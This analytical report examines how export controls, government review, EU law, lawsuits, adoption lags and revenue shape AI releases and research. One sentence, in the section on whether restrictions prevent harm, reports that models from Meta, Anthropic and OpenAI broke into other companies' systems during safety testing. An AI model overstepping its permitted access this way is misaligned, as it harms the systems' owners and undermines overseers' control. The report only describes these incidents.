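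OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the release a "green light", but a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

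Several facts support the official. Lawyers at the firm Skadden note that the order contains no penalties for companies that stay out, though they expect such companies to have a harder time winning government contracts or getting early access to other developers' models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have imposed licensing without a law authorizing it and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

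Critics reply that companies have to consider what the government might do if they refuse. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof that the order created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case from the political left.

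The text of the order does little to answer that concern. Its ban on licensing covers only what the section authorises, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. A company could decline the voluntary review and still lose its right to serve foreign customers soon afterwards. No developer is known to have refused, so nobody knows whether this would happen. What OpenAI and Anthropic went through in June can fairly be called licensing, but two cases in one month do not yet amount to a licensing system.

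Secrecy makes it hard to judge what has happened since. The administration finished its framework in August and showed it only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders don't know the criteria or the names of the trusted partners.

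There is more agreement about the remedy than the dispute suggests. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm before any withdrawal, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and an automatic end to emergency orders after 30 days. The Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks, so it would have met the 30-day limit, but if there had been a written finding, Anthropic could have contested it instead of negotiating in private. In an article in May, 17 days before the export controls, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure.

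### How European law changes launch dates and features

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to document their models and respect copyright law, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers do not need approval before a launch, unlike the makers of driverless cars or medical imaging software in many countries. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

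The strictness of a government's rules on paper is a poor guide to how often or how suddenly it will intervene. Levi and colleagues described the American approach as light-touch compared with the EU's, and on paper it is. But within two weeks of the order, US officials had forced a model off the market everywhere, including Europe.

The AI Act has already changed one feature of Anthropic's models. It requires developers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, and to provide a means of detecting it. In July, Anthropic and 190 other organisations signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do this. Anthropic put an invisible watermark in the output of models released after 2 August and built a detection tool, available at first to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups. According to Anthropic, the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of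 the text, so most users are unlikely to notice it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act affected when Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on its devices for writing and summarising text and editing images. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold the features from EU customers that year because of uncertainty about the law, which requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with certain features of their own. Apple argued that doing so could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

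Apple Intelligence launched in the US on 28 October 2024 but did not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU until 31 March 2025. Mac owners in the EU could use it in American English from the first day. The Commission had placed the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Act's special duties, but not the Mac's. The law therefore probably influenced the date, since Apple offered EU customers the same features on Macs without the delay. Language support may also explain part of the wait, because the March update added French, German and other European languages.

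However, the Act was still in force when Apple released the features in March, so it had not forbidden the launch. It was unclear how much the Act required, and Apple chose to wait instead of launching and arguing about it afterwards. Both the regulation and Apple's caution therefore caused the delay, and a different company might have launched in October.

### How a copyright dispute changed Udio

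Courts can affect a product without reaching a judgment. Udio makes songs from written descriptions. In June 2024 companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest music groups, sued it in the United States for copying their recordings to train its model. Udio replied that such copying was fair use, which American copyright law permits. The claim was a serious threat to a start-up, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or $150 million for 1,000 songs.

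Universal and Udio settled in October 2025 and announced a licensed service for 2026 in which customers would make and share music inside a closed platform. Udio immediately stopped its existing users from downloading their songs. After customers who had paid for downloads protested, Udio gave them 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had already made.

Udio's model could still generate music as well as it had the week before, but users could no longer put a song in a film or upload it to a streaming service, where it might compete with Universal's recordings. This left Udio useful mainly for playing with music rather than producing it.

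The judge never decided whether Udio's training was lawful, so the law had not required this change. Its competitor Suno faced nearly the same lawsuit, but when Suno settled with Warner the following month, its paying customers kept the right to download, within monthly limits. The outcomes differed because the companies agreed to different terms, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the two models' capabilities or from copyright law.

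### Stopped, delayed or reshaped

None of these restrictions destroyed a capability. They changed who could use it, when, or for what.

| Case | What the law required | What the company decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Nothing | To admit selected defenders only | Public waited 63 days for a filtered successor |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Nothing | To block almost everything at first | Everyday questions delayed by 59 days; professional research still restricted in August |
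| Help with AI development | Nothing | To weaken answers secretly, then to redirect requests openly | Reshaped, with the restriction still in place |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | No access for foreign nationals | To suspend all users, then add a classifier | Delayed by 19 days and slightly reshaped |
| GPT-5.6 | Nothing, according to the White House | To accept the government's request | General release delayed by 13 days |
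| Apple Intelligence in the EU | Access for rivals to certain iPhone and iPad features | To wait | Delayed by about five months on iPhones and iPads |
| Udio | Unresolved | To settle and close the platform | Reshaped, with downloads removed |

The longest delay in the table came from a company's response to an ordinary competition law, not from the dispute over national security. The delays to the Mythos models and GPT-5.6 were short compared with the years that buyers often need to adopt a new technology, but not compared with the pace of research. At METR's rate, the best time horizon grows by about half in 63 days.

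Restrictions on particular uses have lasted longer than release delays. A public version of Mythos came out after two months, but in October security professionals still had to apply for its full cyber capabilities. Whether a model is available can therefore depend on the user, since the same model can be open to programmers but closed to virologists.

### Do the restrictions prevent enough harm?

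The case for holding back Mythos Preview was strong. The model found real flaws in software that billions of people use, and the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel repaired the examples that Anthropic described in April. Attackers also have the advantage of speed when everyone gets access at once. Axios mentions a test in which Mythos wrote working attack code for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A company that takes a week to install a repair would be exposed for most of that week.

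However, nobody can count the attacks these restrictions may have prevented, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for both powerful models and caution. It is more useful to ask what each restriction kept from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. By Anthropic's account, the April restriction kept a great deal from them. The June shutdown concerned the same kind of capability but kept almost nothing from them if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, because the small Haiku 4.5 could already write the same demonstration.

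Restrictions on release also do not prevent harm that occurs before a model goes on sale. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third large AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

The harm from delaying a release is easiest to see in biology. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet it kept Fable 5 from professional biologists while programmers were using the model every day. It did so because a mistake could help someone make a biological weapon, and the knowledge needed for a vaccine can overlap with the knowledge needed to spread a disease. Giving verified researchers access reduces the harm from delay without opening the model to everyone, but this started slowly. When Anthropic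 released Mythos 5.1, its life sciences programme had enrolled only its first participants, and access to the model was limited to US organisations.

Restrictions can protect established companies as well as the public. Most of Anthropic's first partners were large technology firms, which got months of early access to the best security tool available. Under the June order, officials would help choose such partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that this would let officials favor some companies over others, but they think the security benefits justify the risk. Nolan reports that critics worry a private rulebook lets Washington quietly decide who gets a head start. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving only one political party early access before an election.

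These restrictions did not consistently favour incumbents. Project Glasswing also included the Linux Foundation and came with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which could not have afforded much use of the model. The export controls restricted the company with the leading model, leaving its rivals without their strongest competitor for almost three weeks. Whether a restriction favours incumbents depends mainly on who chooses the exceptions and whether others can see and challenge the choice.

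Anthropic's limit on AI research is the hardest to defend on grounds of safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the limit let the leading laboratory keep using its best model to advance AI while denying that help to everyone else, which would worsen the imbalance of power without slowing progress at the frontier. Anthropic can answer that the limit also applies to hostile states. But a company that forbids its customers to build competing systems has a commercial reason to draw the limit broadly, and outsiders cannot check how many of the blocked requests concerned national security.

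## Why use lags behind capability

Most of the restrictions on release described above delayed a product by days or months. After release, people still have to find a use for the product, learn when to trust it and change their work to suit it, which can take years.

### Four measures of adoption

Many surveys count anyone who has tried a chatbot once as a user. A stricter measure counts only people who use AI at least weekly. Analysts can also ask what share of all working hours involves AI, or how much more people produce because of it.

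| Measure | Figure | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40% | US adults, August 2024 |
| Any use | 90% | Software developers, 2025 |
| Regular use | Over 70% use AI daily | Software developers, 2026 |
| Share of work hours | 0.5–3.5% | US, August 2024 |
| Effect on output | 0.125–0.875 percentage points of extra labour productivity | US, August 2024 |

Narayanan cites the national figures, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the figures for developers. Weekly use among developers must also be above 70%, since anyone who uses a tool daily also uses it weekly. The national survey is more than two years old, so its figures are probably too low for today.

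If 40% of workers use AI and it assists 2% of all work hours, the average user spends about two hours of a 40-hour week with it. The productivity range is exactly a quarter of the hours range, which implies a 25% gain in each assisted hour. The productivity range therefore seems to have been calculated from hours of use, not measured from what firms produced.

Comparisons with older technologies also depend on the measure. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computers were expensive and that many people use AI only occasionally, so AI adoption may have been slower when measured by hours of use. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, considers smartphones, search and social media better comparisons, and adds that a survey of adults leaves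 out companies that use AI through programming interfaces.

The last objection matters more as AI agents do more work without a person present. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A measure based on human working hours would leave out most of that time.

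### A company that tried to double its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set them a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is added to the shared version. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use.

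The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

AI did not cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared AI users with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

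Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But these checks do not show how useful the additional code was.

### Why people hold back

Unreliable results are the most obvious obstacle. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A user who cannot tell in advance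 which attempts will fail has to check all of them.

Checking takes time, and a simple formula shows when delegation is still worthwhile. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task and time c to instruct an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the person does the task from scratch. Delegation then takes c + (1 − p)T on average, so it saves time only if

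c < pT

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, delegating the task saves time on average only if instructions and checking take less than about 83 minutes. At a 23% success rate, the limit falls to about 41 minutes. Even an agent that always succeeds saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing the task.

Organisations can avoid some of this effort by checking less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so the shift did no obvious harm, at least at first.

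Evidence from open-source software is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code got approval faster than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted.

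Models also lack context that an experienced employee has, such as why an odd piece of code exists or which customer depends on it. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If someone familiar with the project needs only 20 minutes for the same task, and instructing and checking an agent takes 15, delegation saves five minutes. Missing context may also explain why AI raised output by 44% in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

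Liability can make a small error rate unacceptable. A lawyer who files a brief with invented precedents has to answer to the court, whatever software produced them. If AI saves $200 of work on a document but adds a 1% risk of a $50,000 mistake, the expected loss is $500, which exceeds the saving. Using it makes sense only if the added risk is below 0.4%. Narayanan distinguishes legal tasks that process information, such as searching or summarising documents, from those that need judgment, such as crafting an argument. Lawyers can therefore adopt AI for some tasks long before they trust it with others. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* found that 67.5% of pull requests made with AI came from people who did not own the code, yet projects had few guidelines for AI agents.

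Habit delays use even where none of these obstacles is unusually large. OpenAI is one of the main developers of coding agents, yet its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its typical researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the most active tenth more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, though some of that increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

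At the company with the productivity target, the top quarter of AI users by usage roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so this does not prove that heavier use would help everyone. But all the users had access to the same tools, so access cannot explain the difference.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology may also require a different way of working. When factories switched from steam to electricity, many owners first installed one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that had carried power from the steam engine to every machine. The larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan expects something similar with AI. He and colleagues cite research showing that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity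 only alongside new workflows, new skills and less centralised decisions.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Output dips while a firm spends time on training and reorganisation, then rises above its old level. In this invented example, output before the change is 100.

| Year | Time spent reorganising | Gain in the remaining time | Output |
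|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 94.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 12% | 106.4 |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 120 |

Part of the dip is a problem of measurement. In the first year, staff also develop better procedures and skills, which have lasting value but rarely appear in the accounts as output. The later rise then looks larger than it is, because the accounts omit the investment behind it.

A dip does not guarantee a later gain, because a failed project can also begin with one. He and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The slowdown might have been the bottom of a J-curve, or the tools might not have suited the work. Their own study shows a slow rise in pull requests and no dip, but pull requests are an incomplete measure. Reviewers' workload doubled, and spending on one of the coding tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine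 months.

### Much more code but few more releases

In research that the business school MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at later stages of software production. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck can reconcile these figures with the doubling of pull requests. Suppose coding takes a share s of the work behind each release, and AI makes coding k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

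1 / (s/k + 1 − s)

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives 1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.30, a 30% increase in releases, which is what Demirer and colleagues found. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. If coding is also 36% of the work at a company where it sped up by the same factor as pull request output, 2.09, the company would release about 23% more.

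Speeding up another stage can help more than speeding up coding again. If testing and review make up 40% of the original work and automation halves the time they take, releases increase by 76% instead of 30%. This gives companies a strong reason to automate review, even if they are unsure how well automated review works.

The 36% was inferred as the value that makes the two results agree, not measured, and the 180% is the top of a range. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or into software that few people wanted. The download figures suggest that demand is a separate limit, since users have limited time for new programs.

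### Time horizons on real work

Bottlenecks limit what organisations gain from a capability, but Naam argues that AI is also much less capable at work than on benchmarks. In November 2026 he compared the best models' estimated time horizon on benchmarks, 26.7 hours, with time horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The benchmark horizon was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

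The comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. First, the time horizon Naam derived from ECI scores is probably too high, because METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and a model's horizon at 80% is shorter. Second, the 26.7 hours is for the best models available at the start of September, which may not be the ones behind the internal figures. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

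The choice of success rate has an even larger effect. OpenAI reported 46% success on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through the middle of these two ranges gives a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success, close to Naam's figure, but about 2.2 hours at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2-hour horizon. Two points are too few for a precise curve, but OpenAI's data clearly do not support a single ratio of 133.

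Even at the same success rate, the two kinds of horizon measure different things:

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A prepared set, mostly software work | Whatever researchers choose to delegate |
| Human time | Mostly measured, using people with little context | Estimated |
| Judging success | Mostly automatic tests | An AI classifier, in the September report |

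The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The October success rates count only tasks that agents completed without any intervention. If more than half of the successes still involved intervention in October, researchers and agents together completed over 70% of tasks of that length.

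As agents improve, researchers may delegate harder tasks, which would hide progress. They may also get better at choosing suitable tasks, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI itself warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the rise since March.

Some tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his article. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmarks have less of this problem because people have already completed most of their tasks.

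The companies' own reports support Naam's broader point that AI cannot yet do most research alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated research and development as a whole, and that people remain involved even as parts of the work become automated. Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure does not contradict a short horizon for unaided work.

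Agents with short horizons can still be very useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer would make little sense if agents were useful only for 12-minute tasks. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work, so a large gap between an agent's horizon on tests and its horizon in a particular workplace is not surprising. Naam is right that forecasters should not treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task an employer can safely hand over.

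### Slow institutions or missing capabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. Developers can release software to everyone overnight, but people need time to change their routines and learn how to avoid the risks. Organisations and laws change even more slowly. In their essay, they conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that "diffusion occurs over decades, not years".

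The opposing explanation is that current models lack abilities that employers take for granted in people. The models produce unreliable results, need constant checking and miss context. A model that learned how a company works and recognised its own mistakes could join a team much as a new employee does, without the company having to reorganise first. If this explanation is right, the lag should shrink as models improve.

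oliviahelens makes a related but weaker objection. She accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion, but argues that slow institutions do not make AI a normal technology. She also disputes their claim that AI products will continue to need large amounts of hand-written code, since Claude Code has written about 90% of its own.

OpenAI provides some of the best evidence that AI still lacks some needed capabilities. Its researchers understand AI, have access to the latest models and face few of the purchasing rules that delay other firms. Yet in October their agents failed to complete more than half of two- to four-hour tasks unaided. Better management alone would probably not close that gap.

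The study by He and colleagues gives the other side some support. The company took ten months to reach its target, and the gains depended heavily on how much each developer used the tools. After each of three major model releases, AI users showed no clear additional gain over non-users. However, only 36 developers in the sample still worked without AI after the last release, so the test could easily have missed an effect. It also could not detect improvements that reached everyone, such as better automated reviews. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose fastest after one of the releases, Claude Opus 4.5, as the missing-capabilities explanation would predict.

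Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI still lacks some capabilities. They count unreliability among the causes of delay and expect AI to learn some skills only through use. Newsroom America reports that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what would happen if models overcame these weaknesses quickly.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning similar firms to four groups. One group would get a better model, another would get time and training to reorganise around its current model, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. If missing capabilities are the main obstacle, the better model should produce most of its benefit without reorganisation. If institutions are the obstacle, reorganisation should raise output even with the old model, and the better model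 should add little without it. The experiment would have to run for several years, because reorganisation may lower output before raising it, a pattern known as a J-curve.

Comparing existing start-ups with established competitors could provide useful evidence sooner. If organisation is the main problem, start-ups should gain much more from the same model because they have few old routines to change. Analysts could also track the adoption lag for successive capabilities, from when a model becomes reliable enough on real work to when half of its possible users work with it every week. Measuring from a benchmark score instead would mix delays caused by organisation with delays caused by the model, which might not yet be good enough for the job.

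Adoption does not always take decades. More than 70% of developers were using AI daily in 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched. But programming is an unusually easy case because developers can often test an AI's work within minutes and undo mistakes. In other occupations, a better model would reduce the need for checking but would not by itself change who has to approve a decision or who is liable when it is wrong.

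## How rules, revenue and AI itself redirect research

Rules, sales and AI itself also affect what researchers do next. A ban on selling chips to a country gives its laboratories a reason to work on efficiency, revenue from one model helps pay for the next, and AI agents now do part of the work of building their successors. These effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same researchers would otherwise have done.

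### Export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one for processing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the aim as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from US adversaries, particularly China. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed within the limits. Its H800 performed AI training arithmetic as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere, but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A year later the government rewrote the rules to cover the H800 too.

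DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its experts are spread over many chips, so tokens constantly travel between chips and slow connections are a serious handicap. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and arranged the work so that most transfers happened while the chips were calculating. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that they also avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips because the H800's connections were too slow for it. This is unusually direct evidence that a rule changed research.

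The controls explain DeepSeek's other savings less well. Its earlier V2 model compressed the stored keys and values of preceding tokens, so they took up 93% less memory than in the company's previous model. The H800's memory was as fast as the H100's, so the export limits gave DeepSeek no special reason to do this. Compression would help any company that wants to sell answers cheaply, and DeepSeek did cut its prices sharply when it released V2. But a company that can't buy enough chips has more reason than most to use every chip efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

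A rough calculation suggests that ordinary progress accounts for most of the reduction in training compute. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, about six times as much. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which would cut it by a factor of about six over the 21 months between the two releases. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did better than the trend.

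American officials often cite distillation as another explanation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation could explain how a laboratory reaches a given level of capability with fewer experiments of its own, but not how DeepSeek got 2,048 badly connected chips to work together efficiently.

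DeepSeek also tried to replace American chips with Chinese ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips, but that an attempt to train a new model on them had failed for technical reasons. DeepSeek had then reportedly gone back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. That month DeepSeek released V3.1 with an 8-bit number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, so the controls probably hastened this change more than they caused it.

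None of this has made up for the shortage of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for 90 days would take about three and a half years at Huawei's site. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and a developer can combine several sites. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. DeepSeek also publishes most of its methods, so American developers with many more chips can use them too.

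### Laws that count training compute

Some laws regulate AI models according to the compute used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed later that year uses the same number. Compute is an attractive criterion because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. Only a few large companies can reach these thresholds, so the burden falls on those best able to bear it. When the EU chose its threshold, scaling laws also made compute a fair guide to capability.

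Reasoning models weakened the connection between training compute and capability. DeepSeek reported that the extra training behind R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, the model it started from. Together they used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. R1 therefore falls outside the presumption, even though it scored more than 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4, which Caputo lists among the models that already qualify.

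Longer reasoning at run time poses a separate problem, because it can make a model much more capable without adding to the compute used in training. The same model could be harmless at one setting and worrying at another, yet have the same training compute figure at both.

European officials have partly addressed this. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data towards the total, and the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Caputo doubts that this flexibility will matter much in practice, since officials with limited staff need a definite cutoff to decide which models to examine. The leading developers' models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP anyway, and Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above that level in mid-2025. The threshold is more likely to miss a model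 from an efficient follower such as DeepSeek than one from a company at the frontier.

No developer is publicly known to have changed a model's design to stay below a compute threshold. If many had, models might cluster just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but few companies publish the figures needed to check. DeepSeek's R1 was well below that threshold, but the company's shortage of chips is enough to explain this. Developers also have no strong incentive to stay below it, because training a smaller model than planned could lose them customers, while crossing the threshold requires assessments, documentation and reports of serious incidents. Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to design around the export limit, because it could not sell a chip that exceeded it in China without a licence. It offered a compliant chip within weeks of the first controls.

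Lawmakers can avoid the problem by testing for capabilities directly. The American executive order of June 2026 does this with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which applies regardless of how a model acquired them. But nobody can be sure whether a model is covered until someone tests it.

### From sales to the next training run

A developer that earns more can rent more chips, train a better model and earn more again. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so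 combined growth sped up even if neither company's own growth rate did.

If revenue pays for compute, releasing a model late should leave less compute for the one after it. In this invented example, a developer earns $1 billion a month from its current model and would earn $2 billion a month from a new one. It spends half of the year's revenue on compute for the model after that.

| Invented example | New model on time | New model three months late |
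|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $24 billion | $21 billion |
| Compute budget from revenue alone | $12 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Compute budget with $30 billion from investors | $42 billion | $40.5 billion |

If the company relies on revenue alone, the delay cuts its budget by 12.5%. If the budget normally grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay in sales means the company reaches its planned $12 billion compute budget about five weeks late. With outside money, the cut is only 3.6%, or a delay of about ten days. The example leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and stay there, who could make the loss much larger.

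Anthropic's finances look more like the bottom row. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026, as reported by Fortune, shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To have agreed to spend so much, Anthropic must expect rapid growth, further investment or both, and losing a few weeks' sales would hardly affect the plan.

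Export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for most of the last three weeks of June, yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about 144% higher than in the previous quarter. But customers could still use the company's older models, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the controls began, so Anthropic may not have lost much.

Investors watch revenue too, which is the main reason to doubt that outside finance breaks the connection between revenue and spending. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. That is still about 4.7-fold a year, but Todd had wondered whether it could sustain more than twice that rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. If investors expect less, they may finance fewer data centres in later years, while developers still have to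 pay for the ones they have already ordered. Outside money therefore seems to postpone the effect of disappointing sales, and perhaps makes it more abrupt.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can also affect research directly, by doing some of it. Developers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. The simplest evidence is how much code AI agents write. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Agents may use more lines for the same job, and people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

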